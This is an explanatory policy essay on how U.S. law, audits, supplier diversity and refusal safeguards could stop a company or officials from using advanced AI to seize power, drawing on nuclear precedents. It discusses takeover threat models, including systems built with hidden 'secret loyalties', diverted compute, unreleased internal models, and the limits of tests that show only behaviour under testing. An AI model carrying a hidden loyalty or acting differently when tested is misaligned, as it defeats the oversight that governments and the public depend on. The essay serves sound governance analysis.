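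Congress could let companies own reactors and nuclear fuel while keeping every bomb under government ownership, because a power reactor is not a bomb. The same AI model can help design both a bridge and a cyberattack, so no comparable line separates the civilian product from the weapon. Even if the government owned one AI company, others would still have the technology as long as anyone could download a model almost as good as the best public ones.

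A government could treat AI as a weapon without owning it. Private companies make American fighter jets, and the U.S. government controls who can buy them. Unlike Anthropic, though, these companies depend on the government for most of their orders.

### What the government can already do

The American government can hurt an AI company more easily than it can find out what the company is doing. It can stop buying the company's products, as even Lin agreed, and under the 2018 law it can keep them out of military supply chains. It can also restrict exports. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, without a vote in Congress, ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, which took its best public model off the market until the department lifted the order on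 30 June.

The Defense Production Act, the other law Hegseth threatened to use, dates from 1950 and lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. It is unclear whether officials could use the act to make a company supply a product on terms it has never offered anyone. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

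Taking over a company would be much harder. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Even if Congress authorised a seizure, the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. At its November valuation, Anthropic alone would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. In 1946 there was hardly any private atomic industry to buy out. A government could instead settle for less than full ownership. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto some of the firm's decisions.

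Trump has mostly asked AI companies for voluntary cooperation. His executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). In September the heads of the main AI companies signed a further voluntary accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of promises, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

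A company with secret plans could stay out of a voluntary scheme or show officials only what it chose. The East India Company had similar freedom until after it conquered Bengal.

### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A company preparing to seize power would probably use a model it had not released, so the most important question here is how far officials could inspect the company itself.

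The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would go furthest in letting officials see inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, the step most likely to turn a short lead into a decisive one.

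The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the model. This is a strong control on what reaches the public, but if approval applies only to releases, a company would not need it for a model it kept to itself, even its best one.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, with independent testers but no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* summarises the main duties in an earlier version from July. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish reports on it and tell the government about incidents. Larger developers would also need an independent audit every year. The earlier text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes harm from a company's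 own use of a model in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the final definition may be different.

Other bills deal with parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act covers only systems offered to third parties. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have officials track how much AI research was being done by AI, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. That could give them early warning, but not the power to stop anything.

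Delay is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would double five times at its recent pace, a 32-fold increase. Trump might also veto any of these bills.

California could act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state's governor for emergency shutdown orders, continuous independent evaluation and a cap on the computing power a company can use for AI research done by AI. The cap is the most relevant to a secret takeover because it would apply to work that never left the company. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

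Some companies are also asking for rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees and letting the government block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. These rules would bind Anthropic, but they would also bind its competitors.

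### If officials held the technology

State control of advanced AI would protect against a seizure of power by a company but could make one by officials easier. Most people who have taken over states were military officers or politicians who already held some state power, and state control would give advanced AI to people in the same positions.

Nuclear weapons were little use for seizing a state, but AI that could replace soldiers and officials would be as useful for this to a president as to a chief executive. If the government merged all the leading AI companies into one national project, it would also eliminate the competitors whose AI could be used to detect or resist a takeover.

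Anthropic's two restrictions were partly about this danger. Amodei had written in January that democracies needed firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent what he called "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The phrase "all lawful uses" is reassuring only if the law is adequate and someone outside the government can enforce it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court that its ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour.

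Thayer (2026) makes a serious case for the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Speaking for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer argues that an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. The limits Anthropic wanted might seem reasonable, but another company could set worse ones, and the public could not vote its managers out. Governments also answer to courts and legislatures in ways that companies do not.

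Those checks work poorly on secret projects. Congress funded the Manhattan Project though nearly all its members knew nothing about it. Truman, who had investigated military spending as a senator and then served as vice president, learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. If officials ran a frontier AI project with the same secrecy, the public would have little control over it even if the government owned it.

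Nationalisation would therefore mostly replace the danger of a private group seizing the state, which has little precedent, with the danger of a seizure from within government, which has much more. It might still be worthwhile if a company was about to gain an overwhelming lead. Otherwise, rules that let officials inspect and stop private work but not direct it would leave power more divided.

### Shared access

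One way to divide power is to give several institutions access to the same AI. If Congress, the courts and rival companies could all use systems as good as a plotter's, they could look for signs of a plot and defend their computers against it.

NATO's nuclear arrangements are a rough precedent. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Allied pilots still train to drop American bombs, which American troops guard in Europe. Under these arrangements, the allies help use the weapons but cannot use them independently, because the United States can withhold the bombs at any time.

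Access to AI over the internet has the same flaw, since in June Anthropic cut off all users of two models to comply with one order. A legislature that ran its own copy on its own computers would be safer. It could also use the copy for defence, for example to find weaknesses in its software before a plotter did, whereas a share in a bomb cannot stop anyone from stealing another bomb. But each copy is one more that a thief or foreign spy could steal, and the most capable models are dangerous in the wrong hands.

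### Several independent suppliers

An army that bought AI from several companies would not depend on any one of them. Two competing laboratories have designed American nuclear weapons since 1952, when the government opened the second one at Livermore, California. Each reviews the other's work. But the government owns both laboratories, and neither has ever commanded a weapon, whereas AI suppliers would be private companies whose products might fly the army's drones.

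Buying from more companies can increase the risk. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in its systems. If any one company's machines were enough for a coup, the chance that at least one supplier was disloyal would be 27% (1 − 0.9^3), compared with 10% for a single supplier. If a coup needed the machines of at least two companies, the chance that enough suppliers were disloyal would fall to about 3%. To get that lower risk, the army would have to organise its forces so that no supplier's systems could win alone. These figures hold only if the three companies' faults are unrelated. If the companies trained their models with the same tools or on the same data, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

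Competition among suppliers protects the state from coercion by any one company, but it also weakens each company against the government, because officials can replace one that refuses to help them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

### Outside auditors

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with the records. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI auditor has no similar quantity to check, because a company can copy a model and still have the original. Tests also measure only how a model behaves during testing.

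Auditors can at least track computing power. In Davidson's example, an executive secretly diverts 1% of a company's computers, which would leave traces in the company's usage records and electricity bills. Auditors would also need to know who can use the strongest models and who is exempt from the usual limits, and a standard safety test would not reveal either.

Iraq shows what can happen when inspectors see only what their hosts declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme, part of it at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought wider powers to visit undeclared places. AI auditors who work by invitation are in a similar position to the inspectors in Iraq. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be more like the Nuclear Regulatory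 Commission's resident inspectors, who work full-time at American nuclear power stations. But they would depend on the government, so they would be better at catching disloyalty in a company than in a president.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Military AI could be designed to refuse to take part in a coup, whoever gave the order. That would replace some of the protection that human soldiers now provide. The coded lock on a nuclear weapon is a much simpler safeguard. It checks only whether someone has entered the right code, not whether a president's order is legal or sane. In 1973 Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

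A military AI would have to judge whether an order was legitimate, as Hering wanted to do. It would need to recognise that arresting a group of legislators was part of a coup, even if the order called them terrorists or a plotter had split the job into harmless-looking steps. Human soldiers also get this wrong, but thousands of them judge separately and some may refuse, whereas copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake.

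Such a safeguard would also bring back the always/never dilemma. A machine that refused too readily might fail in a real war, and the appeals court in Washington accepted that fear as a valid reason to exclude Claude. Under the court's reading of the 2018 law, a future administration could treat a supplier as a risk because its AI would not obey an order the administration considered lawful. Congress could prevent this by writing the duty to refuse into law and having engineers from the government and rival companies test the safeguard. It would still have to decide who could change the rules, since whoever controlled the next update could remove the refusal.
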